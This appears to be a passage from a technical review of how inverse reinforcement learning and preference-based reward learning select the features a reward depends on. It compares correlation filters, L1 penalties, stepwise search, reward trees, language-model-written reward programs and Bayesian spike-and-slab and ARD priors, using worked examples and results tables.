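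The tasks were the four walking and running robots described earlier, with polynomial terms up to degree three as candidates. The researchers compared the filter with raw state variables, hand-picked features and two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL. An adversarial method trains a neural network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network takes for the expert's. The table gives average true returns:

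| Robot | Features kept | Filter | Raw state variables | Hand-picked | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 1,222 | 975 | 628 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 4,923 | 4,991 | 2,186 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,233 | 872 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | 1,681 | 1,095 | −389 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The filter did best on every robot. It reached between 73% and 81% of the expert's return on three robots and slightly exceeded the expert's return on the Ant, though returns there varied so much between runs that the difference means little. Random selections from the pool did far worse on every robot, so the ranking is clearly better than chance at picking useful features.

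Baimukashev and colleagues credit the small number of weights for the advantage over adversarial methods, whose reward networks had 609 parameters and usually need much more data. But on the Ant, even the raw state variables beat AIRL by a wide margin, so part of the gain there must come from fitting a simple linear reward, whichever features it uses. The second paper didn't compare the filter with using all candidates, which had tied with it on two of the three earlier tasks. It also changed the pool, the probability formula and the trajectories at once, so the results don't show how much the corrected formula helped.

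The 0.78 correlation between inferred and true returns on the HalfCheetah is impressive for a method that never saw the true reward, but all 150 trajectories came from the expert, so we can learn little from it about how the reward scores bad behaviour. The policy's return is better evidence, because the policy learned from scratch and could have exploited errors in the reward, yet it still reached 81% of the expert's return.

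The inferred reward is also short enough to read and edit. Its most prominent term is forward velocity, with a weight of 1.59. Doubling that weight raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. But six of the 12 terms contain forward velocity, five of them multiplied by something else, such as a joint's velocity. A filter that scores features one at a time doesn't account for overlap between them, so it tends to select near-duplicates together.

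### What a one-at-a-time score misses

In the example with the apple in the corner, the expert cares equally about the distances to the laptop and the person, and the apple's distance has a correlation of 0.6 with each. A filter given the true returns would still rank the apple first, because its correlation with the return is 1.2/√2 = 0.849, compared with 1/√2 = 0.707 for both the laptop and the person. With 150 trajectories, the F-statistics would be about 381 for the apple and 148 for each of the others.

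No choice of k selects only the right two features. Keeping two gives the apple and either the laptop or the person, depending on chance. If the laptop is kept, an ordinary least-squares fit gives it a weight of 0.44 and the apple 0.94. Keeping all three gives the correct weights. Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore interactions, but say that the later IRL fit accounts for them. The fit can do this only for features that pass the filter, so keeping too many features is safer than keeping too few.

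A filter can also miss a relevant feature completely. Suppose the laptop and the person are towards opposite ends of the table, so that the two distances have a correlation of −0.5, and the expert cares twice as much about the laptop as about the person. Moving away from the person is good in itself but usually brings the cup closer to the laptop. The two effects cancel exactly, so the person's distance gets a score of zero. Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2009), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, proved that whenever relevant features correlate with one another, there are some weights for which at least one of them scores zero.

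### Filters and L1 compared

The same work contains the closest thing to a direct comparison between filters and L1, although it concerns ordinary regression with a known outcome. Marginal regression, the method in its title, scores each feature by its correlation with the outcome and keeps those above a threshold. It selects the right features if every relevant feature scores higher than every distractor, a requirement that Genovese and colleagues call faithfulness. L1 needs the irrepresentable condition instead. Neither condition implies the other, as three versions of the coffee task show:

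| Expert's weights (laptop, person) | Correlation between the two distances | Distractor's correlation with each | Filter scores (laptop, person, distractor) | Can the filter select the right two? | Can L1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.85 | No | No |
| 2, 0.5 | 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.97, 0.24, 0.49 | No | Yes |
| 2, 1 | −0.75 | −0.2, 0.6 | 0.88, 0.35, 0.14 | Yes | No |

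In the second row, the filter fails because most of the distractor's score comes from the laptop, which places it above the person, a feature the expert cares about less than the laptop. The irrepresentable condition depends only on the signs of the true weights, so L1 still selects the right features as long as the penalty is small. In the third row, the laptop and the person are at opposite ends, and the distractor is a bowl near the person. L1 keeps the bowl at every penalty that also keeps the person. The filter ranks all three correctly, but the person's correlation with the return is negative, and only the later fit can correct the sign.

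Genovese and colleagues conclude that L1 is safer when the relevant features are uncorrelated, while the filter handles strongly overlapping features better and is somewhat easier to tune. In their simulations, the two performed comparably over a range of settings. They argue that matching L1 is enough to make the filter preferable, since it takes much less computation.

The elastic net lies between the two, and *A Comparison of Hamming Errors of Representative Variable Selection Methods* (2022) analyses the connection. As its L2 penalty grows, each weight depends less on the other features and more on the feature's own correlation with the outcome, which is why the elastic net gave the apple the largest weight in the earlier example. When the penalty is very large, it selects features just as a filter does.

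The saving in computation matters less in IRL than in regression. Scoring p candidates on n trajectories takes on the order of np operations, while a standard algorithm for L1 regression takes p³ + np² to compute the solutions for all penalties. For the Ant's cubic pool, that is about 600,000 operations against 69 billion. But both approaches need at least one IRL fit, and each fit in the second paper ran for 50 rounds, with a million simulation steps of reinforcement learning per round. The filter mainly reduces the amount of data needed, because the IRL step has to estimate 20 weights for the Ant instead of 4,059.

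But the filter needs more assumptions than L1 within IRL. It requires an estimate of how often each state occurs, which L1 within IRL can avoid by using the probability of the expert's actions given the starting state. It also relies on frequent trajectories being good ones and on each relevant feature showing a correlation by itself.

Neither paper by Baimukashev and colleagues includes an L1 baseline, so there is no evidence on whether their filter selects better features for IRL than L1 would. An easy test would have been to predict the pseudo-labels from all candidate features at once with an L1 penalty, which also needs no reinforcement learning. The second paper rejects linear regression on the full pool because it overfits, but that objection applies to regression without a penalty. All the experts in both papers were simulated policies, whereas people have habits, such as always reaching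 around the same side of the table, that make some behaviour frequent without making it preferred.

### Later filters

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. In the fast-jet Chase task, the reward is highest at a distance of 20 units, so if the distances in the data are spread evenly on both sides of 20, distance and reward will hardly correlate. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, would detect the relationship. But it wouldn't correct the ranking in the apple example. For variables that follow bell curves, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²), which still puts the apple first at 0.64, with the other two features at 0.35 each.

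*MIST* (2025), which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information, also tries scoring features jointly. It learns a weight for every feature so that the weighted sum carries as much information as possible about the outcome. In tests with 32 synthetic features, this learning was more accurate and stable with its estimator than with two older ones. These tests had a known outcome, so using the method on demonstrations would still require a stand-in for the reward.

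Causal knowledge could replace correlation scores. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* starts from a graph of which outcomes cause which others, and treats an outcome as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, if speed and road surface were the only causes of passenger discomfort, a reward that included both could leave discomfort out. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the minimum-cost set of features that covers every outcome the designer wants covered. This removes redundancy, but the designer has to know the causal links and specify which outcomes matter, and reward inference is supposed to discover which outcomes matter.

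Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, score features by how much they vary across demonstrations. A person trying to keep the cup upright will keep its tilt nearly constant, so low variance suggests that the feature matters. This is close to the reverse of the correlation filter, which can detect a feature only if it varies. Some features vary little for physical reasons, so the researchers simulate policies that pursue each feature and policies that ignore it, then check which group's variance is closer to that of the demonstrations.

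High variance is harder to interpret, because a feature that the person forgot about looks the same in the demonstrations as one that doesn't matter. The model of the demonstrator multiplies each weight wᵢ by a number βᵢ that represents how much attention the person pays to that feature, and the demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ. The method therefore uses a language model to remove features that a typical person wouldn't care about, then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the remaining high-variance ones. In the simulated coffee task with four distractors, this matched or beat asking about random features in every condition. A study with 12 people and a real arm found that naming the neglected feature led to better demonstrations, but the robot always named the right one, so the study didn't test the language model's filtering.

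In later work, Merker and colleagues used the same scores to prepare for preference questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and starts from scratch on the neglected ones. Across 20 simulated settings, the trajectories it rated highest after five questions were on average 13.0% better than with the standard method. Sometimes the filter wrongly flagged a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, so the robot discarded a good estimate and started out worse until the answers to its questions made up for the lost information.

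## Can features be added, built or dropped while the reward is fitted?

Stepwise methods, unlike filters, fit a reward using one set of features, check how well that reward explains the expert's behavior, then change the set and fit again.

Forward selection starts with an empty set. It fits a reward to each candidate feature separately and keeps the one that explains the data best. It then tries every remaining candidate alongside the first, keeps the best pair, and continues until another feature no longer helps much. Backward elimination starts with the whole pool and in each round removes the feature whose absence harms the fit least. Recursive elimination is a version that needs less computation because it fits only once per round and drops the feature with the smallest standardised weight.

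Forward selection needs 114 fits to choose four of the 30 jet features, backward elimination needs 455, and recursive elimination needs 27. Trying every set of four would take 27,405. Even 114 fits is a lot in IRL, because each one requires solving the control problem many times. Choosing 20 of the Ant's 4,059 cubic features by forward selection would take 80,990 fits, or about four trillion simulation steps at the 50 million per fit that Baimukashev and colleagues used.

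Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, reduce the computation by approximating the reward locally around the demonstrations, so they never have to compute a full policy. Maximum entropy IRL also makes it possible to search with fewer fits. After each fit, the model gives an expected total for every candidate feature, including those not yet in the reward. If the features are standardised, the candidate with the largest gap between this total and the expert's average is the one whose weight would improve the fit fastest. Adding that candidate without trying the others reduces the Ant's 80,990 fits to about 20. With preference labels, fitting a reward doesn't require solving a control problem at all.

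Stepwise methods can succeed where a filter or an L1 penalty fails. In the example with the apple in the corner, an ordinary fit on unlimited data gives the apple a weight of zero, so backward elimination drops it first. Forward selection adds the apple first, then the laptop and the person, and keeps the apple even though its weight is zero by the end. A backward pass afterwards would remove it.

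Forward selection finds the feature that the filter missed when the laptop and the person stood at opposite ends of the table, because once the laptop feature is in the reward, the part still unexplained depends on the person. Backward elimination would find it too, but it needs a reliable first fit on the whole pool, which is impossible with thousands of candidates and 150 trajectories.

### Matching pursuit against L1

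Orthogonal matching pursuit is a fast form of forward selection for regression. At each step, it adds the candidate feature most correlated with the residual, the part of the outcome that the current features don't explain. It then refits the weights of all the selected features and recomputes the residual. It stops when no correlation exceeds a threshold.

*Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (Painter-Wakefield and Parr, 2012) compared this approach with L1 methods for fitting value functions, which give the total future reward to expect from each state under a fixed policy. The learner in these experiments observed the rewards directly and did not have to infer them.

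A 2004 theorem by Tropp guarantees that matching pursuit selects exactly the right features in noiseless regression if the irrepresentable condition, which L1 needs, would hold whatever the signs of the true weights. Because Tropp's condition covers all possible weights, it is stricter than some cases need. For example, the apple in the corner fails it even when the expert wants the cup close to the person, although L1 and matching pursuit would both pick the right features in that case.

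Painter-Wakefield and Parr adapted matching pursuit in two ways. The first, OMP-BRM, turns the problem into ordinary regression. The reward in a state equals that state's value minus the discounted average value of the next state. OMP-BRM applies the same subtraction to every feature and regresses the reward on the results, so Tropp's guarantee carries over.

The second, OMP-TD, keeps the features as they are and uses the Bellman residual, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. This residual can mislead even when the features don't overlap at all. Take a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9 and one yes-or-no feature per state:

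| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True value | 0 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1 | 0 |

Only the features for states 2, 3 and 4 are needed. But OMP-TD picks the feature for state 1 first, because the residual equals the reward before any feature is in the model, and the reward is largest in magnitude in state 1. The mistake becomes visible only after the other three features have been added, and a longer chain can make that delay arbitrarily long.

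On six standard problems with between 208 and 2,227 features, OMP-TD was generally at least as accurate as two L1 methods, and considerably faster. For the same threshold, it kept a similar number of features, which is surprising because it never removes any. With very few samples, it was less stable than the others. On one problem, two of 100 datasets gave very poor results, apparently because OMP-TD added a feature that was active on only one sample.

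The six benchmarks measured the error in the value function, not whether the selected features were the right ones. Painter-Wakefield and Parr checked selection in one constructed case that met Tropp's condition, with three relevant features and 997 random ones. Using 200 sampled transitions, both variants picked the three relevant features first. These results are encouraging for reward inference in terms of speed and fit, but they give little evidence about finding what an expert cares about. A feature can predict future reward just because it lies on the way to something rewarding, as a doorway does when the goal is behind it.

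### Building features out of conditions

Selecting from a pool doesn't help if the expert cares about a combination that the pool lacks. Suppose a driver likes going fast except near the police. Let F be 1 when the car is fast and P be 1 when a police car is close. With a reward of w₁F + w₂P, speeding up adds w₁ whether or not the police are close, so no choice of weights expresses this preference. A third feature for being fast near the police would solve the problem.

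Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build such combinations automatically. The user supplies a large collection of simple component features, and the algorithm, FIRL, alternates between two steps. In the optimisation step, it looks for a set of state rewards under which the demonstrated actions are optimal. Many sets meet this condition, so it chooses one that the current features can express most closely.

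In the fitting step, the algorithm grows a regression tree that predicts these rewards from the components. Each branching point tests one component, such as whether a police car is within two car lengths. Each leaf becomes a new feature, equal to 1 in states that meet all the conditions on the path to that leaf and 0 elsewhere. Levine and colleagues describe these features as logical conjunctions of the components "that are relevant to the example policy." The algorithm drops any component that no branch tests, so it builds and selects features at the same time. The new features can also be used to transfer the reward to another environment, provided the components have a meaning there.

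They tested FIRL on a simulated three-lane highway with many irrelevant components. A "lawful" expert avoids speeding in the right lane, and an "outlaw" avoids speeding near police cars. The comparison included maximum margin planning, which learns a linear reward, and a boosted version of it that builds extra features by training classifiers to tell the expert's path from the learner's. The table gives the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, where lower is better, and the average speed:

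| Method | Lawful: distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 2.410 | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 0.025 | 2.314 | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| Boosted, starting from one speed feature | 0.088 | 2.410 | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Boosted, starting from all features | 0.113 | 1.068 | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.111 | 1.068 | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 0.202 | 1.054 | 0.164 | 1.055 |

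Building features without selecting them didn't help. The boosted method with all the features did no better than the linear one, and the policies from both slowed to the minimum speed after a short distance. The boosted method's results look much better in the table when it starts from a single feature known to matter, and it matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimals. But videos of the resulting policy show it sometimes speeding in the right lane, the one thing the lawful expert avoids, so average speed was a poor check on whether the learner had found the right features.

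Levine and colleagues think FIRL has the advantage because its optimisation step covers every state, while the boosting classifiers use only two paths. The advantage was small when measured by mispredictions of the lawful expert's actions, at 22.9% for FIRL and 27.0% for maximum margin planning.

### Where FIRL goes wrong

A year later, the same three researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun, showed FIRL's main weakness in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They used a grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. The other colours were distractors. The expert was noisy, and FIRL did consistently worse than their new method. FIRL "learned an overly complex reward under which the suboptimal expert would have been ..." Its optimisation step has to make the demonstrated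 actions optimal, so the tree adds branches to fit the expert's mistakes.

An L1-type penalty, in the form of a Laplace prior, had the opposite problem in this test. It improved the results of maximum entropy IRL, so removing distractors helped, but the linear reward couldn't combine the two colour conditions. On a highway with a police rule like the outlaw's, earlier methods, including FIRL, nearly matched the new one on the training road when the features were simple yes-or-no conditions, but they fell well behind on new roads. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier rewards were reasonable where they were learned but didn't use the correct features.

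FIRL can also have problems when the demonstrations aren't noisy. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the coloured-object test with an expert that followed the optimal policy. FIRL built 21 features, while their Bayesian method needed four and gave better policies. They attribute this to FIRL's tree, in which every state belongs to exactly one leaf. If an expert cares separately about three yes-or-no conditions, an additive reward needs three weights, but a tree needs eight leaves to cover all the combinations.

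### Reward trees for the fast jet

Tree methods that learn from preference labels have an easier search, because testing a new branch needs no reinforcement learning. Bewley and Lecue proposed reward trees in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, and the fast-jet study refined them. A reward tree is a set of nested rules, such as "altitude below 50", with a separate reward for each leaf.

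Bewley and colleagues build the tree in stages. They first ignore the features and estimate a return gᵢ for each trajectory i by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the labels. Next they need a way to turn returns into rewards for individual steps. If trajectory i has Tᵢ steps and spends nᵢ of them in a leaf, the leaf's reward is

r = Σᵢ nᵢ(gᵢ/Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢ

Suppose two 20-step flights have returns of −10 and −60, which average −0.5 and −3 per step. A leaf with six steps from the better flight and two from the worse one gets a reward of (6 × −0.5 + 2 × −3)/8 = −1.125. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a good flight raises the reward of every state it passes through, including the bad ones. It still proved more robust than several more complex alternatives.

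The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step the algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data, and keeps the split that results in the fewest wrongly predicted labels. With 200 flights of 20 steps and 30 features, there are up to about 120,000 possible first splits. The tree stops growing when no single split reduces the errors or when it has 100 leaves.

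Pruning then works back towards the root, repeatedly merging the two neighbouring leaves whose merger results in the fewest errors. It then keeps the version of the tree with the best balance between errors and number of leaves. Features that no remaining rule uses drop out of the reward.

The reward and the policy improve together. After every flight, the simulated expert compares the new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, the algorithm updates the tree, and a planner uses the new reward for the next flight. Bewley and Lecue's original version kept extending the existing tree, which locked in poor early choices. The refined version grows a new tree from scratch each time, and its rules still tend to stabilize as labels accumulate.

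### What the trees selected and how well they flew

Most of the evidence on feature selection comes from one tree, the best of ten for the Chase task. It has 17 leaves and so 16 rules, which means it can use at most 16 of the 30 features. It uses all four features in the true reward, in broadly the right directions, but also others, including closing speed. Bewley and colleagues call the extra features a sign of causal confusion but suggest they may do no harm. For example, penalising a growing distance to the other aircraft could help the planner. This tree led to slightly better flying than the true reward did.

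The tree learned the altitude limit of 50, and only eight of 500 flights went below it. It did not learn the ideal distance of 20. The smallest distance in any of its rules is 43.3, so it has no rule against flying too close. The researchers suspect that the labels contained too few comparisons to show the difference, and that choosing the comparisons actively would help.

They measured performance by the share of the gap between a random policy and one using the true reward that the learned reward failed to close. A value of 0 is as good as having the true reward, 1 is as bad as random, and negative values are better than the true reward. The table gives medians over ten runs with 1,000 labels, with the best run in brackets. The last column is for trees grown by the original rule, which splits leaves to reduce the variance of the return estimates:

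| Task | Neural network | Tree, split to reduce label errors | Tree, split to reduce variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The neural networks performed best on every task, though the refined trees came close on Chase and Land. Trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest reward, an exact weighted sum of three features on the list. A tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. A linear reward with an L1 penalty should do well there, but the study didn't include one.

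On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the labels more accurately than the networks did but led to worse flying. This is another case where predicting preferences more accurately did not produce better behaviour.

The networks succeeded on Follow despite its 27 distractors, whereas Tien and colleagues' networks failed on Reacher, which has only eight. One likely reason is that the jet's labels continued to cover the current policy's behavior as it changed. But Tien and colleagues' attempt to collect labels this way failed, so other differences may matter too, such as the jet's planner using a dynamics model trained in advance and looking only ten steps ahead.

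Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) report in *Reward Learning with Trees*, a companion paper on the same experiments, that the simulated expert could give the wrong answer about 20% of the time before performance dropped significantly. Cutting the labels or the flights to a quarter of their original number caused no major drop either. The networks usually stayed ahead, but their lead in flying performance tended to shrink as the data got worse. It is unclear how well these results hold for pilots, whose mistakes may be systematic.

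### Trees compared with L1

Trees handle thresholds and interactions without anyone listing them first. L1 can select them only if they are among the candidate features. Ten thresholds for each of the 30 jet features would make 300 yes-or-no candidates, and all pairs of those would add 44,850 more. Most of these would have near-duplicates, and L1 chooses badly among near-duplicates.

Growing a tree greedily can miss an interaction between two features when neither helps alone. Suppose the user wants a cup upright when it is full and upside down when it is empty, so that it drains. If cups are full half the time and upright half the time, independently, then neither "full" nor "upright" alone predicts what the user prefers. No single split reduces the errors, so the tree stops growing before it combines the two features. Fitting with an L1 penalty would find the combination if the pool of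 features included their product. Bewley and colleagues recognise greedy splitting as a limitation and call for better criteria.

Trees also have the problem of the apple in the corner. A tree tends to split first on the feature most strongly related to the return, which here is the apple's distance. Pruning can't correct this, because it merges leaves from the bottom up and can remove the first split only after removing every split below it. With L1, a feature that entered early can still be dropped as the penalty changes.

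An early split also determines which data are available to all later splits, so a few different labels can change much of the tree. The number of leaves changed in a similar way across the ten runs, but that doesn't mean the trees used the same features. L1 is also unstable in which of two near-duplicate features it keeps, but swapping one for the other changes little in the rest of the reward.

A tree can limit the harm when a distractor gets into the reward, because each leaf's reward is an average of the per-step returns in the data and so can't exceed the per-step return of the best trajectory. A tree would therefore give the coffee robot no more reward for spinning its wrist at 40 radians per second than at any other speed in the same leaf. The drawback is that improving within a leaf also brings no extra reward. The Chase tree, for example, has no distance rule that separates 40 units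 from the ideal 20.

Both kinds of reward are easy to read when small. For Follow, three weights are clearer than a tree with about 20 leaves. For Chase, the rule about altitude is easier to check than a curve. Bewley and colleagues could also trace that rule to its evidence. The low-altitude leaf contains 30 steps from four flights, and 49 labels compare one of those flights with a flight that visited the neighbouring leaf. In all 49, the expert preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. The rule is correct, but readers of the tree can see that its evidence comes from only four flights.

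### Newer trees, and rewards written as programs

*DT-PBO* (2025) learns a decision tree directly from pairwise comparisons and measures the uncertainty in its estimates, which makes it easier to choose informative questions. It compares single objects described by their attributes, so it doesn't have to divide a return among steps.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses such a tree to help people choose between designs with conflicting objectives. In its worked example, three designs have objective values of about (0.2, 0.55), (0.4, 0.37) and (0.8, 0.11). The user prefers the middle design to both others, and the first to the last. A tree can represent these preferences with two thresholds on the first objective alone. A weighted sum needs both objectives, because with only one it would always rank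 an extreme design first. The features that appear to matter can therefore depend on the form of the reward as well as on the expert.

A reward written as a program can combine thresholds, sums and interactions. In GRACE, Sapora and colleagues show a language model some expert trajectories and ask it to write several reward functions in Python. They score each function by how well it separates the expert's states from other states. The model then revises the better functions using their code, examples of states they score badly and the reward each state received. Next, the researchers train a policy on the best function and add its trajectories to the negative examples for another round of revision. If the policy exploits the reward, the next version of the code has to address that.

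The table compares average returns on four simulated robots with those of the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL, which had 200 expert trajectories:

| Robot | True reward | Program by GPT-4o | Program by Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
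| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The programs did best on the Ant and worst, relative to the other methods, on the Humanoid. The differences on the Hopper and Walker are small compared with the variation between runs. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. The prompts didn't describe the robots, but code for their true rewards has been public for years, and the models may have learned it in training. Sapora and colleagues guarded against this in separate maze tasks by including three new levels they made.

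*CORE* (2026) infers reward programs for software agents that operate apps through a screen. It turns each of the expert's actions into a sentence, identifies the key steps and writes a function that rewards them. Selecting features means deciding which steps are key. Both this method and GRACE's score for separating expert states from others can mistake the expert's habits for goals. If every demonstrator closes a pop-up window before placing an order, only the language model's general knowledge can indicate that placing the order matters and closing the pop-up doesn't.

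## What does a Bayesian treatment of relevance add?

A Bayesian method gives each feature a probability of being relevant. Filters, L1 penalties, stepwise searches and trees return one set of features, which doesn't show whether another set would explain the data just as well.

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes for rewards as

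P(reward | data) = P(data | reward) × P(reward) / P(data)

P(data | reward) comes from a model of the expert, such as the maximum entropy or Bradley-Terry model. P(reward) is the prior, which describes how plausible each reward was before anyone saw the data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, P(reward | data). A feature's inclusion probability is the posterior probability that its weight is not zero.

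### Laplace priors and spike-and-slab priors

The L1 solution is the most probable set of weights in the posterior under a Laplace prior, but the rest of the posterior doesn't help select features. The prior is continuous, so each weight has zero probability of being exactly zero, and every inclusion probability is 1 regardless of the data. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) likewise notes that almost no weights sampled from the posterior are exactly zero. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) proved that when few features matter, the full posterior is also "useless for uncertainty quantification". No single value of the penalty λ is both large enough to push irrelevant weights to zero and moderate enough to avoid shrinking the relevant ones too much.

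A spike-and-slab prior gives each weight a probability 1 − θ of being exactly zero (the spike). With probability θ, the weight comes from a wide distribution (the slab). Take a feature that is uncorrelated with the others, and let t be its fitted weight divided by the standard error. If the slab is a bell curve with a variance g times the squared standard error, a formula from Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, gives

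odds that the feature matters = θ/(1 − θ) × exp(g t² / (2(1 + g))) / √(1 + g)

The exponential grows as the feature improves the fit. The square root counts against adding a feature at all, and more heavily if the slab is wide. For a weight three standard errors from zero, the inclusion probabilities are:

| Slab variance g | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

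The data are the same in all four cases, so a researcher who reports a 90% chance that a feature matters should also report the prior. The prior matters less when the evidence is stronger. In an example from *High-dimensional confounding adjustment using continuous spike and slab priors* (2017), a coefficient of 0.4 always enters the slab, while the inclusion probability for a coefficient of 0.2 ranges from near 1 to near 0 depending on the prior.

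Spike-and-slab priors can solve the example with the apple in the corner, where L1 failed at every penalty, because they penalise the number of features more than the size of the weights. Suppose the random error in the expert's scores has variance 1 and g equals the number of trajectories. After 50 trajectories, the data typically favour the laptop and the person over the laptop and the apple by tens of thousands to one. Adding the apple to the laptop and the person typically divides the odds by about six, because it hardly improves the fit.

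The spike-and-slab lasso is a compromise that uses a narrow Laplace distribution for the spike and a wide one for the slab. According to the review *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020), the method's most probable weights include exact zeros, so it selects features without a separate cut-off. As the spike narrows, the method moves from something like L1 towards an exact spike at zero.

### Two near-duplicates

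Suppose the apple is right beside the laptop in every demonstration, and each distance has a prior inclusion probability of 0.1. The data are 1,000 times as probable if at least one of the two features is in the reward as if neither is. Barbieri and colleagues show that with a slab that takes the correlation into account, including both near-duplicates explains the data no better and no worse than including one. Multiplying each prior probability by 1 or 1,000 and rescaling gives:

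| Features in the reward | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.004 |
| Laptop only | 0.09 | 0.472 |
| Apple only | 0.09 | 0.472 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.052 |

Each feature has an inclusion probability of 0.472 + 0.052 = 0.524, and the probability that at least one matters is 0.996. L1 would typically keep only one of them. Faletto and Bien (2022) proved this in *Cluster Stability Selection* for highly correlated proxies for the same quantity.

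The inclusion probabilities alone are ambiguous, because two unrelated features with weak evidence for each could also have probabilities of 0.524. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, therefore report credible sets. A 95% credible set is a group of features with at least a 95% chance of containing a relevant one. Here the laptop and the apple form such a set, so the researcher knows to collect a demonstration with the apple somewhere else. Wang and colleagues developed their method for genetics, where many variables are almost perfectly correlated and the outcome is known, so using it for IRL would take further work.

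A common rule keeps every feature with an inclusion probability of at least one half. Adding a third near-duplicate, such as a bowl next to the apple, lowers each one's probability to 0.37. The rule then discards all three, even though the probability that at least one matters is above 99%. *A Bayesian decision-theoretic approach to sparse estimation* (Li, Tokdar and Xu, 2025) describes this failure and proposes choosing the threshold from the data.

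Near-duplicates can also distort the prior. If every feature starts with an inclusion probability of one half, the prior probability that at least one of ten near-copies of a measurement matters is 99.9%. Lowering each copy's inclusion probability to 0.067 brings the group's probability back to one half. Barbieri and colleagues suggest this kind of correction for exact copies but say that the right correction for other patterns of correlation is far less clear. The many overlapping terms in a polynomial pool have those other patterns.

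### A relevance parameter for every feature

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) selects features without searching through subsets of them. It gives each feature's weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero with its own variance, then chooses the variances that make the data most probable, averaged over the possible weights. If a feature doesn't help, a wide prior puts probability on weights that predict badly, so the best variance is zero, which removes the feature.

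In the single-feature formula above, the data are most probable when g = t² − 1, or zero if t is between −1 and 1. ARD therefore removes a feature completely only if its fitted weight is within one standard error of zero. The fitted weight of a pure noise feature falls outside that range about 32% of the time, and the feature then keeps a small variance, so researchers still need a cut-off.

*Bayesian Automatic Relevance Determination for Utility Function Specification in Discrete Choice Models* (Rodrigues, Ortelli and colleagues, 2019) used ARD to infer what matters to travellers from 10,692 survey answers. The 1,188 respondents chose between a train, a car and the Swissmetro, a proposed rail line. The model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. Candidate features included travel time, cost and time between departures, along with their logarithms and their interactions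 with age, trip purpose and season tickets. Features that describe one variable, such as the effect of cost in each age group, shared a variance so that the method would keep or drop them together.

To test feature selection, the researchers replaced the real answers with simulated ones from nine formulas they had written. ARD recovered the formulas almost exactly from pools of 252 and 602 candidates. In one case it chose the logarithm of travel time instead of another transformation that had a correlation of 0.998 with it. It also missed an interaction between cost and luggage, and the researchers couldn't explain why. For one formula, they added random noise features until the pool reached 3,000, and ARD still found exactly the right terms. That run took about five hours on a laptop, compared with ten minutes for 252 candidates.

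Selection also improved predictions. For the same formula with 602 candidates, a model using every candidate correctly predicted 60.2% of held-out choices, ARD predicted 63.8%, and a model given only the true terms predicted 63.6%. This is good evidence that ARD can select features from people's choices when the candidates include the right terms and there are thousands of answers, though a robot's user will rarely give that many.

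### Gaussian process IRL

Levine and colleagues used ARD in the Gaussian process method that outperformed FIRL, their earlier tree-based method, on noisy demonstrations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so the reward can be nonlinear without a list of products and thresholds. Its kernel measures how closely the rewards of two states x and x′ go together:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ Λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

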